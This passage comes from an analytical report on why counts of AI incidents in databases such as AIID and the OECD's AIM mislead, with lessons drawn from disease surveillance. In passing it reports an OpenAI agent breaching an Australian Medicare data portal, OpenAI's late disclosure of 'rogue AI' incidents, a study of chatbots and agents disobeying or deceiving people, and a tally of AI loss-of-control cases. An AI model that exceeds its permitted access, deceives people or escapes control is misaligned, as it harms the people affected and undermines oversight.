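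Delay probably does not explain the whole fall, however. A total published in spring 2024 listed 123 incidents for 2023. Subtracting the 87 from the first half of the year leaves about 36 for the second. A year later, the total for 2023 was 149. Even if all 26 additional incidents belonged to the second half, it would have had only 62. Surfshark was right that fewer incidents were on record for the second half, but the difference was smaller than it looked, and some of it may reflect fading interest after the excitement over ChatGPT.

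The length of the delay depends on the kind of incident. Atherton sorted the May–July batch into themes. In the theme covering chatbots and self-harm, violence or other risks to people, only one of the 11 incidents happened between May and July, and nine date from 2025 or earlier. In the theme covering AI agents and cybersecurity, seven of the 11 incidents happened in those three months. Families and prosecutors often need months to make a case public, whereas a hacked company may announce the breach within days. Atherton also says he was working through older reports of chatbot harm, so some of the delay arose within AIID.

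If that pattern is typical, a chart of incidents by type for the first half of 2026 would understate chatbot harm much more than hacking. Chatbots' share of incidents would appear to shrink, then grow again as older cases were added.

The incident dates are imprecise. Eighteen of the 144 fall on the first day of a month, where about five would by chance, so editors probably use that day when they know only the month or the year. Long-running events have no single right date. A four-year catfishing campaign is dated 13 July 2026, and a complaint about cameras that recorded truck drivers over several years is dated 1 January 2020. Moving a date by a few weeks can distort a monthly total but hardly affects a yearly one.

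### Late discovery and late disclosure

An event enters AIID only after someone publishes a report and a contributor or editor then finds and processes it. AIID now offers a chart of its "reporting lag", which AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* defines as the gap between the incident date and the publication of the first report. A nowcast of AIID's counts also needs the delay between that publication and the event's entry in AIID, which the chart doesn't cover.

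Either part of the delay can be short or long, as two entries on the front page of the AI Incident Database (AIID) in November 2026 show. A self-driving bus hit a stone wall in the Japanese city of Toyooka on 9 November, and AIID listed the accident within about a week. The other entry describes a romance scam in Taiwan that began in 2022 and allegedly used voice-changing software. Prosecutors indicted 57 people on 2 September 2026, and AIID listed the case about ten weeks later. The first part of the delay in the Taiwan case lasted about four years, and more editing at AIID could not have shortened it.

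The company that runs an AI agent may be the only one able to report an incident involving it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, according to the Information Age article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Any public count of June's incidents made in July or August would have left out the breach.

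The company may also be slow to notice an incident. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI rated two newly disclosed incidents as critical but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. We can't calculate the usual delay for such cases from the published ones, because incidents that OpenAI has yet to discover are missing.

OpenAI also publishes incidents in batches. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers a batch of six, and Forlini's article covers another of four. Each batch appears as a spike in a chart by disclosure date, while a chart by incident date spreads the same cases over months that readers may have assumed were complete.

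### How yearly totals change

Stanford's AI Index is probably the most widely quoted source of AIID's yearly totals. Its charts start in 2012, eight years before AIID existed, so they must count incidents by the date they occurred. The latest year is therefore always the least complete.

The 2024 edition of *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024) gave 123 incidents for 2023, up 32.3% from an implied 93 in 2022. The 2025 edition (Reuel, 2025) gave 233 for 2024, up 56.4%, which implies 149 for 2023. The total for 2023 had therefore grown by 26 incidents, or 21%, between the two editions.

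Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) compares 362 incidents for 2025 with 233 for 2024. The 2024 figure is the same as previously reported, so the report seems to have reused it instead of counting that year's incidents again.

Surfshark found 91 incidents for 2022 when it downloaded the data on 16 June 2023. A snapshot that a group of forecasters used in 2025 had 98 incidents for 2022, 149 for 2023 and 215 for 2024. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) gave an early figure of 346 for 2025.

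| Year of incident | Earliest count | Later counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 (Surfshark) | 93 (AI Index 2024, implied); 98 (forecasters' snapshot) |
| 2023 | 123 (AI Index 2024) | 149 (AI Index 2025, implied); 149 (forecasters' snapshot) |
| 2024 | 233 (AI Index 2025) | 215 (forecasters' snapshot); 233 (AI Index 2026) |
| 2025 | 346 (Voice&Data) | 362 (AI Index 2026); about 403 with the May–July 2026 entries |

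The last figure, 403, is the sum of the AI Index total for 2025 (362), which probably dates from early 2026, and the 41 incidents from 2025 that AIID added between May and July. It is 11% higher than the published total, but would be lower if editors have since merged or removed entries. Any incidents from 2025 that AIID added between the AI Index count and the end of April would raise it.

Delay cannot explain the 215 in the forecasters' snapshot, because late reports only add to a total. The forecasters had joined AIID's incidents to a separate set of classifications, so incidents not yet classified may have dropped out. Editors can also merge two entries or correct a date. Whatever the reason, the gap of 18 incidents shows that data preparation can change a year's total by 8%.

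These revisions affect the growth rates that readers take from the AI Index. If each year's first count is compared with the next year's first count, growth was fastest in 2024 and then slowed. The total rose by 89% in 2024, from 123 to 233, and by 55% in 2025, from 233 to 362. The published rates of 32%, 56% and 55% for 2023, 2024 and 2025 suggest instead that growth jumped in 2024 and then held steady. The 2024 rate is too low because the 2025 edition compared a new count for 2024 with a count for 2023 that included an extra year of late additions.

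The 2026 edition compared the two years fairly, apparently by accident, because it did not update the figure for 2024. If it had, and the 2024 total had grown by 21% as the 2023 total did, the AI Index would have compared 362 incidents with 282 and reported growth of 28% instead of 55%.

Comparisons between years should therefore use counts taken equally long after each year ended, for instance three months. Another remedy is to wait for final counts, which is safer but means the reader learns about each year a year late. The 2023 edition of the AI Index used a different database, AIAAIC, whose entries go through a lengthy verification. According to The Decoder's *Incidents of AI misuse are rapidly increasing* (2023), that edition therefore had no final figure for 2022.

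### Whether nowcasting works for AIID

The basic formula gives different estimates for 2025 depending on which earlier year supplies the share. The first AI Index count for 2023 was 83% of the total a year later. If the same share holds for 2025, the 362 incidents counted for that year should become about 440. The count for 2022 went from 93 in the 2024 edition to 98 in the forecasters' snapshot, so the first figure was 95% of the second. With that share, the estimate for 2025 is about 380. AIID had already passed 380 by July 2026, if the sum of 403 is right.

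The range of 380 to 440 is less certain than its width suggests, because it rests on only two past years. Both shares are also probably too high, since neither year was complete when the later count was made. The May–July 2026 batch alone added three more incidents from 2023 and one from 2022.

To estimate growth, one has to follow the same quarter through several batches, as in the triangle. A single batch shows what share of a quarter's incidents AIID normally has by the end of it only if incidents happen at a constant rate and AIID's effort never changes. Under those assumptions the share is 39%, because 56 of the 144 dated incidents happened in the quarter in which AIID added them. Dividing 56 by 0.39 to estimate the quarter's total gives 144 again, and the same calculation would return the number of dated incidents in any batch.

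AIID publishes downloadable snapshots of its whole database. By comparing successive snapshots, researchers could find out when each incident first appeared and fill in a real triangle. Forecasters have suggested this, but so far they have used a cruder adjustment for part-year counts.

Even a full reporting triangle could not predict how many incidents AIID will eventually hold for 2025, because that depends on how hard its editors search in 2027 and 2028. When a disease report is late, a doctor has usually made the diagnosis already and the form will arrive. Most AI incidents have no such form. An article about one may have been online for years, but the incident enters AIID only if somebody goes looking for it.

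Such searches have added entries to AIID from the start. According to the AI Incident Database's account of its own history, people compiled early entries by running Google searches and reading the relevant results on the first three pages. An incident from 2012 that entered AIID this way has a delay of at least eight years, but the press may have covered it the next day. Including such incidents in a delay estimate would suggest that a large share of incidents from every recent year is still missing. The Kosovo search would have a similar effect on estimates for 2025.

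Disease nowcasting assumes that reports arrive at a stable pace, but AIID's pace picked up in May–July 2026 and has risen further since. By mid-November the incident numbers on AIID's front page had reached 1828, 210 more than at the end of the July batch, or roughly two a day. A nowcast based on the old delays will overestimate the latest quarter if the editors are getting to new incidents sooner, but may underestimate it if they are working through old ones.

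For AIID, nowcasting can give a rough range for last year's total, but not a reliable estimate for last quarter or for a single type of harm. A fixed window would probably be more useful. Analysts could count only incidents that entered AIID within 12 months of happening, and leave out any year whose incidents have not all had 12 months to be added. This would give every year's incidents the same time to enter the database and exclude older incidents found in later searches. Changes in the speed and effort of AIID's editors would still affect the counts.

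### Why delay cannot explain the long rise

Right truncation lowers the most recent counts, so it usually hides growth in a chart by incident date. Booth (2026) reported that the first ten months of 2025 had already produced more incidents than all of 2024. This comparison was biased against 2025 because the period was two months shorter and the reports had had less time to arrive, so delay does not explain the increase.

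Reporting delays can create a false rise in incident counts in two ways. First, clearing a backlog raises the count by entry date, but only until the backlog is gone. Second, if reporting speeds up, each year's data is more complete when the AI Index counts it than the previous year's data was when it was counted.

The yearly totals limit how much of the rise this second effect, faster reporting, can explain. The first count nearly tripled, from 123 incidents for 2023 to 362 for 2025. For faster reporting alone to cause that, the share of a year's incidents that AIID holds at the first count would also have to nearly triple. But the 123 were already 83% of the 2023 total known a year later, and raising that share to 100% would increase the count by only 21%. Even if the 2023 total eventually reached 200, complete and instant reporting could have raised the first count by only 63%, which is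 still far below 362.

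## Changing definitions, classifiers and counting rules

A reported event is counted only if it meets the database's definition, so changing that definition can raise or lower the count even when harm and reporting stay the same. In one Canadian province, a new definition of Lyme disease more than doubled the number of confirmed cases for the same five years.

### Lyme disease in Nova Scotia

In January 2023, Nova Scotia changed its definition of a confirmed case of Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. Until then, a confirmed case required both a positive laboratory test and clinical evidence of illness, which public health nurses collected from doctors. Since the change, laboratory evidence alone has been enough.

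*Changing case definition* (Nsitem, Cram and colleagues, 2026) applied both definitions to data from 2018 to 2022. The old definition gave 1,745 confirmed cases and the new one gave 4,238, or 2.4 times as many. The new definition took effect in 2023 and gave another 2,058 confirmed cases that year.

Joining the two official series would greatly overstate the increase in cases. The old definition gave an average of 349 cases a year, so the 2,058 cases in 2023 would look like a sixfold increase. Under the new definition, the earlier average is 848 and the increase is 2.4-fold. The change of definition and the growth in cases therefore contribute about equally to the apparent sixfold increase.

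The trend also depends on the definition. Between 2018 and 2022, the rate of confirmed cases fluctuated without a clear trend under the old definition but rose clearly under the new one, so the choice of definition can hide an increase as well as create one.

The gap between the two counts widened over time. Nsitem and colleagues express it as a yearly percentage but do not give the formula. It cannot be a percentage of the old count, because the new definition added 143% over the whole period, more than the highest yearly figure of 129%. The figures do make sense if the researchers divided the difference by the average of the two counts, which gives 83% for the whole period. If d is that percentage written as a decimal, then:

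new count ÷ old count = (2 + d) ÷ (2 − d)

| Year | Published difference | New count ÷ old count |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 33% | 1.4 |
| 2019 | 18% | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 62% | 1.9 |
| 2022 | 129% | 4.6 |

The gap probably widened because staff had less time to follow up positive tests. Under the old definition, a positive test became a confirmed case only if somebody followed it up. The province had less capacity for this during the COVID-19 pandemic, and follow-up of Lyme disease never fully recovered. Doctors may also have seen little point in sending in the clinical details. As positive tests increased, a growing share of them never became confirmed cases.

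The new definition can count old infections as new cases, because antibodies can stay in the blood for years. This becomes more common as more people have had the disease, and it could explain some of the recent rise.

In April 2021 the laboratories also adopted a test procedure that is about 25% more sensitive to early Lyme disease and no more likely to give false positives. To see whether this explained the trend, Nsitem and colleagues reduced the cases after 2020 by 25%, and the count still rose. For 2023 this leaves about 1,540 cases, 1.8 times the average for the five years before. The reduction probably removes too many cases, because the test improved only for early disease and a 25% cut offsets a 33% increase, not a 25% one.

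The number of tests grew in much the same pattern as the number of cases, and the sensitivity analysis does not adjust for that. Doctors may have found more cases because they tested more people, as with legionellosis, or more people may have needed a test because infected ticks had spread. Two antibody studies suggest that at least some of the growth in cases is real, since the share of people in Nova Scotia who tested positive rose from 1% to 1.6% between 2012 and 2023.

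### Abrupt changes

The United States made a similar change to its Lyme definition in 2022, when states with many cases began to report them on laboratory evidence alone. *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition* (Kugeler, Earley and colleagues, 2024) compares the first year of the new definition with the average for 2017–2019, leaving out the two years when the pandemic disrupted reporting. Cases rose by 69%, from 37,118 to 62,551, which the paper attributes to the new surveillance methods rather than to a higher risk of infection.

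State figures support them. Annual reported cases rose from 144 to 5,052 in Massachusetts and from 4,345 to 16,798 in New York. These two states account for 68% of the national increase, and both had earlier cut back on investigating cases because of the workload. In Pennsylvania, which used to report the most cases, the count fell by 19%.

A stricter definition can make a growing disease seem to decline. *A proposal for changes to the European Union syphilis surveillance case definition* (Petty-Saphon, Brady and colleagues, 2019) describes how Ireland raised its laboratory threshold for syphilis in 2016 to count only recent, infectious cases. Laboratories had been reporting many old infections that officials later had to remove.

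| Eastern health region | Before the change (30 months) | After the change (24 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases notified | 1,102 | 662 |
| Later removed | 415 (38%) | 24 (4%) |
| Notified per month | 36.7 | 27.6 |
| Left after removals, per month | 22.9 | 26.6 |

Notifications fell by 25% a month, while the cases that remained after checking rose by 16%. Some of that rise was probably real, because Ireland had a syphilis outbreak at the time.

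The most abrupt change came in Hubei, China. According to *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media*, China issued seven editions of its diagnostic criteria for COVID-19 in the first months of the pandemic, and Hubei began to apply the fifth on 12 February 2020. The next day, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2020) noted 14,840 new cases from Hubei overnight. Doctors had diagnosed 13,332 of these without laboratory confirmation, and China had not reported such cases before.

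WHO kept its own total to laboratory-confirmed cases and asked China when the clinically diagnosed patients had fallen ill. In its report for 14 February, WHO (2020) listed Hubei's cumulative cases in two columns, 36,602 confirmed by a laboratory and 15,384 diagnosed clinically. Readers could then follow the laboratory-confirmed count across the change in definition without mistaking the new rule for a surge in infections.

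### What AIID and the OECD count

AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event", which includes near misses that AIM would usually record as hazards. The table compares how the two databases treat the same material.

| Material | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that has happened | Incident | Incident |
| Harm that an outsider prevented just in time | Incident | Usually a hazard |
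| A known danger that has not yet led to an event | Issue, listed separately | Hazard |
| A lawsuit over an earlier harm | Report added to the existing entry | Often a new entry |
| A study that describes a general pattern | Issue | Sometimes an incident |

The total depends heavily on which categories are counted. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the databases, AIID had 1,460 incidents, while AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. AIM was about six times as large as AIID, or about ten times if hazards are included. A chart that counts hazards in some years but not others would show a false jump or drop.

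Both organisations have changed their rules since they began collecting.

| Date | Change | Likely effect on the number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | AIID introduces "issues" and "variants" | None or a decrease |
| May 2024 | The OECD publishes its definitions of incidents and hazards | None until AIM applies them |
| November 2024 | AIM switches to language models that apply these definitions | Unknown |
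| October 2026 | AIID's new guide allows separate entries for a campaign and for events within it | An increase |

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that AIID had a backlog of reports that did not qualify as incidents. One was about an AI "prosecutor" in China that had not yet harmed anyone, and another was a general warning about deepfakes in online relationships. The new "issue" category allowed the database to include such reports. This should not have changed the incident count, since they had not counted as incidents before.

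A "variant" is a new event that closely resembles a known incident and involves the same AI system. Editors can link it to the known incident instead of counting it separately, which limits the count when a popular chatbot repeats the same mistake. In 2022 a variant had to have the same causes as the original. The current guide by Atherton and McGregor requires only substantially similar causes, so more events can qualify. Editors may still create a new incident if merging would hide important differences.

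Under the guide of 1 October 2026, an influence campaign with three well-documented deepfakes could produce four entries, one for the campaign and one for each deepfake. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create an entry for every post or image, and they say the guide partly records what editors were already doing, so the count will not necessarily jump in October. The new rules do not automatically apply to old entries, so AIID will contain entries made under different rules for some time.

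These dated changes cannot explain why AIID's first published yearly count rose from 123 incidents for 2023 to 362 for 2025. The 2022 change came before both years, and the 2026 guide came after Stanford had published both totals. A gradual change is harder to rule out because the database keeps adding rules. For example, its editors could have become more willing to accept minor deepfakes without announcing it.

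Krause, Brodhun and colleagues (2006), in *Reliability of case definitions for public health surveillance*, tested how consistently health departments across Germany applied case definitions by asking them to classify written case examples. Participants would have reported 90% of the cases that met the definition, but 23% of the cases they would have reported did not meet it. The odds of classifying the clinical picture correctly were about three times as high when the definition was a checklist rather than a description.

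AIID's five-question test resembles such a checklist, but questions do not remove all disagreement. Paeth and colleagues found that people who classified AIID incidents by type of harm still disagreed after several rounds of clearer questions and examples. AIID could check its own consistency by having editors judge a mix of old and new submissions with the dates removed. If they accepted submissions that earlier editors had rejected, the threshold for inclusion would have fallen.

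### How one event becomes several AIM entries

Articles that appear after AIM's four-day window can still be added to the right entry, but only if the software finds the match. According to the OECD, the software compares a summary of each new event with the ten most similar summaries already in AIM, and a language model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

Suppose a teenager dies in March after long conversations with a chatbot, the family sues in September, and the company settles the following January. The articles about the lawsuit and the settlement appear long after the four-day window, and they may cover the court case more than the death. If the language model doesn't match them to the first entry, AIM will hold three entries for one death, the last in the following year. Duplicates are more likely when there are many similar lawsuits, because the right entry may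 not be among the ten given to the model. In AIID, all these articles belong to one incident.

In the self-harm search by Mengesha and colleagues, AIM had eight entries for one individual case in 2024 and 77 for three in 2025, or about 26 per case, because it included duplicates and general articles. The number of entries per case more than tripled, which distorted the trend as well as the counts. These ratios come from only four cases on a subject that attracts heavy press coverage, so they are weak evidence about AIM as a whole, but they show why dividing AIM's counts by a fixed number would not correct them.

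### News about incident counts

AIM has also recorded news about incident counts as incidents. In March 2026, newspapers covered a study of nearly 700 cases in which chatbots and AI agents had disobeyed or deceived people. AIM recorded this coverage as a single incident, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*.

The entry lists 15 articles about the same study. AIM's language model classified 14 as describing an incident and one as describing a hazard, on the grounds that that article reported no direct harm. The classification therefore depended on how a journalist had written up the study.

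AIM also made a single entry, the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, for a tally of more than 300 cases in July of AI systems escaping their users' control. Each of these entries adds one to AIM's count, however many cases the study or tally contains, and some of those cases may already have their own entries. Two extra entries make little difference to AIM's average of 326 incidents a month, but nobody appears to have measured how common such entries are. A monthly tally that made the news every time would add 12 incidents a year.

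### How one AIID entry can cover many victims

Some AIID entries concern one person, as with a deepfake of Ukraine's first lady, Olena Zelenska, while others cover many. Paeth and colleagues mention a single entry for a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes. Another entry concerns claims that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say who the individual victims were in that case, or whether there were any.

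Among its entries on chatbots and self-harm, AIID counts a company's statement about thousands of users the same way as one family's complaint.

Counting entries can misrepresent the trend in harm if the average number of victims per entry changes. Suppose AIID records ten scams with one victim each in one year, then nine more of these and one large operation with 50 victims the next. Both years have ten entries, but the number of victims rises from 10 to 59.

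Editors cannot always separate the events, because journalists often combine them into a larger story and leave out the details needed to tell them apart. Health agencies can avoid this problem by counting outbreaks and patients separately. AIID could similarly record the minimum number of people harmed in each entry. Because it has no such field, Mengesha and colleagues had to use a language model to estimate how much harm each entry described.

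### When a report changes its source

Stanford's AI Index switched from the AIAAIC database to AIID between its 2023 and 2024 editions. AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", which suggests a wider scope than AIID's, and Paeth and colleagues note that the two databases use different methods. The growth rates in the 2024 and later editions use only AIID counts, so the switch does not affect them. But a chart that combines figures from the 2023 edition with figures from a later one mixes two definitions.

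Labels do not always make such changes clear. Our World in Data's chart of the AIID series still has "incidents and controversies" in its title, perhaps left over from the older source. European syphilis data have a similar problem. Petty-Saphon and colleagues report that in 2016, 18 countries used one of three versions of the EU definition, and ten more used another definition or did not specify one. The European database also did not fully record Ireland's changes.

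### Classifiers as diagnostic tests

A new classifier can find more incidents in the same news, just as a more sensitive test will find more infections in the same patients. AIM switched to a new classifier in November 2024.

Until then, AIM used a much smaller language model than today's, which Event Registry had trained to recognise sentences about AI incidents. In a validation test described in the OECD's *Event Registry data*, the model found 90% of the true examples (recall), and 89% of the examples it flagged were correct (precision). The model also used a looser definition, which covered potential harm and even "deviations from expected performance".

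Since November 2024, the OECD has used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o to apply its newer definitions. Its description of the method doesn't report the models' recall or precision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the switch raised or lowered the count. AIM's record of 435 incidents in January 2026 and its average of 326 a month both date from after the switch, but the tenfold rise since early 2020 that Zero Hedge presented compares counts from before and after it.

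Even good accuracy in a test can produce many false entries in practice. In the validation data for the old model, 245 of the 339 examples were true incidents. In AIM's daily intake of about 1,000 events, true incidents are rare, so there are far more chances to accept something by mistake. The number of entries is:

entries = true incidents × recall + other events × false positive rate

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 daily events are true incidents and that a model finds 90% of them but wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. It will record 9 true incidents and about 10 false ones, or about 19 in total. The next table shows what happens if the amount of AI news or the model changes while the number of true incidents stays at 10.

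| Situation | True entries | False entries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 events, 1% false positives | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 2,000 events, 1% false positives | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| 1,000 events, 0.5% false positives | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Doubling the amount of AI news raises the total by about half, with no increase in harm. Halving the false positive rate lowers the total by about a quarter. These rates are invented, and AIM's second check, on the individual articles, should remove some false entries. But if a substantial share of AIM's entries are false, its count will tend to rise with the volume of AI news.

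The OECD may have changed its instructions to the models again since 2024. Its published method has three categories: incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The model's explanation of its decision on the July tally also discusses two categories that are not in that method, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". A health agency would want a dated record of such a change, because adding a category can move borderline events out of the incident count.

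MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify incidents by type and severity after AIID has accepted them. Two expert reviewers classified ten incidents separately and then agreed on a final answer to each question. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares these final answers with those of eight language models.

The experts often disagreed at first. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models matched the experts' answers on severity, cause and general type of risk at least as closely as the experts had matched each other. But four of the eight models did worse than chance on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act.

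The models also differed in consistency. Across three runs on the same incident, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. A less consistent model adds more random variation to the labels, which matters most in categories with few incidents.

After the researchers clarified the instructions on the AI Act, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the level of agreement between the experts on all five sets of categories. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because with ten incidents one changed answer can move a score by 10 percentage points, and the researchers improved the instructions using the same ten incidents. The study also did not test whether models can decide what belongs in the database, the decision that determines AIM's total.

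MIT plans to reclassify all of AIID's reports with the new model and instructions. This is better than using them only for new incidents, which would create a break in the data at the date of the switch. Reclassification may still change published trends. TIME has used the tracker's data, so the fall in misinformation and discrimination that Booth reported for 2025 could look different.

### Applying one definition to every year

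The best remedy is to apply one definition to all years. Nova Scotia could do this because its laboratories had kept positive results that nobody had followed up. Even there, the main database was incomplete for 2018, so the researchers had to get raw laboratory data and estimate the ages of 54% of that year's patients. Kugeler and colleagues could not do the same for the whole United States and conclude that the new definition rules out detailed comparison with earlier data.

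The OECD says it is reclassifying AIM's older incidents and hazards with the current method. This can remove events the old model wrongly accepted. The OECD would have to search the original news again to recover events the old model wrongly rejected, and it does not say it is doing so.

Correcting only one kind of error can make the trend less accurate. With a recall of 90% and a precision of 89%, the old model would turn 100 true incidents into 101 entries, 90 of them correct and 11 false, so the missed incidents and false entries nearly cancel out. If reclassification removes the 11 false entries, 90 remain. If the new model then finds all 100 true incidents in a later year, with no false entries, the corrected series would rise by 11% with no increase in harm, while the uncorrected one would have stayed almost level.

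AIID is better placed to apply new definitions to old data because it keeps the text of its reports, publishes snapshots and has stored many non-incidents as issues since 2022. But it lacks articles that nobody submitted because they clearly fell outside the rules at the time. Researchers can therefore apply a stricter definition to old data much more easily than a looser one. For example, they could count only deaths and physical injuries to identifiable people, which AIID's rules have covered since at least 2022. This series would be smaller and more erratic, and changes in attention and reporting delay would still affect it.

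For future changes, a database can apply the old and new rules side by side for a while and publish both counts, as WHO did for Hubei. If the rule depends on a language model, the database also needs to be able to run the old model. The company behind a commercial model can withdraw it, but the OECD could keep its own copy of an open-weight model.

Counting cases under both definitions for a short period does not give a reliable conversion factor for other years. In Nova Scotia, about 1.2 times as many cases met the new definition as the old one in 2019, and 4.6 times as many did in 2022. Multiplying the old count for 2022 by 1.2 would have missed about three quarters of the cases that met the new definition.

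## Growth in use and harm per use

Even if detection, reporting, timing and definitions stayed the same, a rising incident count could reflect more use of AI systems or more danger per use. Suppose a robotaxi company doubles its fleet and its cars injure 20 people in a year instead of 10. The 10 extra injuries are real harm, but the cars are no more dangerous than before.

Whether the total or the harm rate matters more depends on the decision. A hospital treating the injured needs the total. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver needs the harm rate, and so does a regulator checking whether a safety rule has worked.

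### Why health agencies can usually calculate rates

Epidemiologists separate the growth of a disease from the growth of a population with an incidence rate:

incidence rate = new cases ÷ (people at risk × length of time)

A city of 1 million people with 50 new cases in a year has a rate of 5 per 100,000. If the city grows to 1.2 million and has 60 cases, ten more people have fallen ill but the rate is the same.

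Health agencies can usually take the population from a census. A country's population rarely changes by more than a percent or two in a year, so case counts and rates per resident nearly always show the same trend. But the number of residents is only a rough measure of exposure. If a warm spring sent more people into the woods, the rate of Lyme disease per resident would rise even if the risk per walk stayed the same.

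AI incident databases usually have no measure of AI use to divide their counts by, and use can grow so fast that the number of incidents rises while the rate per use falls. Dividing by the general population would not help, because it changes so slowly that the trend would be almost the same as in the raw count.

### From a monitoring question to a trajectory

Mengesha and colleagues propose using public data to estimate exposure and harm separately. The analyst starts with a monitoring question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For chatbots, they consider conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask in how many of these per calendar year the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The precise wording keeps the analyst from dividing the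 count of one kind of event by the number of opportunities for another.

The analyst then estimates the number of harmful events and the exposure for two consecutive periods, using the best evidence available:

| Tier | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | One authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined, such as user numbers and surveys |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts |
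| 4 | No estimate, because the experts disagree or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

Confidence in the result depends on the weaker of the two estimates. Incident databases provide only a minimum count of harmful events. A language model searches AIID for matching entries and estimates how many harmful events each describes. In a small test on two questions, its decisions matched those of human raters about as well as the raters matched each other. If it finds fewer than three full matches in either period, the analyst is not supposed to infer a trend from the database.

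Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm rate for each period. The directions of the two trends then determine the trajectory:

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

If the evidence does not establish the direction of both exposure and the harm rate, the question is "unclassifiable". The labels do not show whether total harm rose or fell. If exposure triples and the harm rate halves, the trajectory is Mitigating, although total harm has grown by 50%. If exposure halves and the harm rate rises by 50%, it is Concentrating, although total harm has fallen by a quarter. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want analysts to publish the underlying estimates with every label.

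A simulation carries the uncertainty through to the label. For each of the four estimates, the analyst chooses an uncertainty factor *u*. A factor of 2 means that the true value probably lies between half and double the estimate. The computer then draws many random values for each quantity from a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, whose median is the estimate and whose standard deviation is:

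σ = ln *u* ÷ 1.96

With this width, 95% of the draws fall within the chosen range. With H for the number of harmful events and E for exposure, each set of draws gives two trends:

exposure trend = ln(E₂/E₁)

harm-rate trend = ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁)

A trend between −0.05 and 0.05, or about 5% either way, counts as flat, and a draw with a flat trend is unclassifiable. The program then makes a final adjustment for trends whose direction is unclear. For each trend, it subtracts the share of draws in the less common direction from the share in the more common one. The product of the two differences is the total weight that the four trajectories share, and the rest goes to "unclassifiable". If the harm rate falls in half of the draws and rises in the other half, the difference is zero and the four trajectories get no weight.

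The analyst sets the uncertainty factors by judgement. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal method for choosing them, so a percentage from the simulation is only as reliable as those guesses.

### Robotaxi crashes

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which damaged only property.

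Companies do not have to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so NHTSA does not adjust the crash counts on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page for exposure. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the miles. For 2024, they interpolated between totals from an industry association and got 57 million. For 2025, they started with Waymo, the largest US operator, which had driven about 170 million miles in total by December. They put Waymo's share of the industry's miles between 49% and 68% and estimated an all-time industry total of about 300 million miles, 187 million of them in 2025.

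| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Estimated miles | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.42 | 5.46 | × 0.58 |

The number of crashes nearly doubled, while the crash rate fell by 42%. The simulation gives 91% weight to Mitigating, 2% to Escalating and 7% to "unclassifiable".

The mileage estimate is rough. The 68% figure is Waymo's share of the crash reports, which equals its share of the miles only if all companies have the same crash rate per mile. Using 49% alone would give about 234 million miles in 2025 and 4.4 crashes per million, while using 68% alone would give about 137 million miles and 7.5 crashes per million. The rate falls in both cases. For it to have stayed level, the vehicles would have had to drive just 108 million miles.

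A change in the reporting rules is a more serious problem. Until 16 June 2025, companies had to report every crash with any property damage. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) then introduced a $1,000 threshold for crashes that damage only property. Companies must still report crashes below the threshold if no other vehicle was involved or if the automated vehicle struck another vehicle or an object. But if another driver hits a waiting robotaxi and causes less than $1,000 in damage, the company no longer has to report it. NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, which reduces duplicates.

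Both changes lower the count for the last six and a half months of 2025 and make the improvement look larger than it was. Waymo (2025) expected fewer reports, said its all-crash rates before and after the changes were not directly comparable, and stopped comparing them with human drivers' rates. Mengesha and colleagues did not adjust for the changes and gave the crash counts an uncertainty factor of only 1.1.

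Waymo's figures give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. In 43% of its reported collisions through 2025, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Suppose the new rule removed 43% of all crashes after 16 June from the count, and that 60% of the year's crashes happened after that date because the vehicles drove more. The true number for 2025 would then be about 1,380, or 7.4 per million miles. The rate would have fallen by 22% instead of 42%, and the weight on Mitigating would drop from 91% to about 48%. The real effect is probably smaller, since many slow collisions remain reportable.

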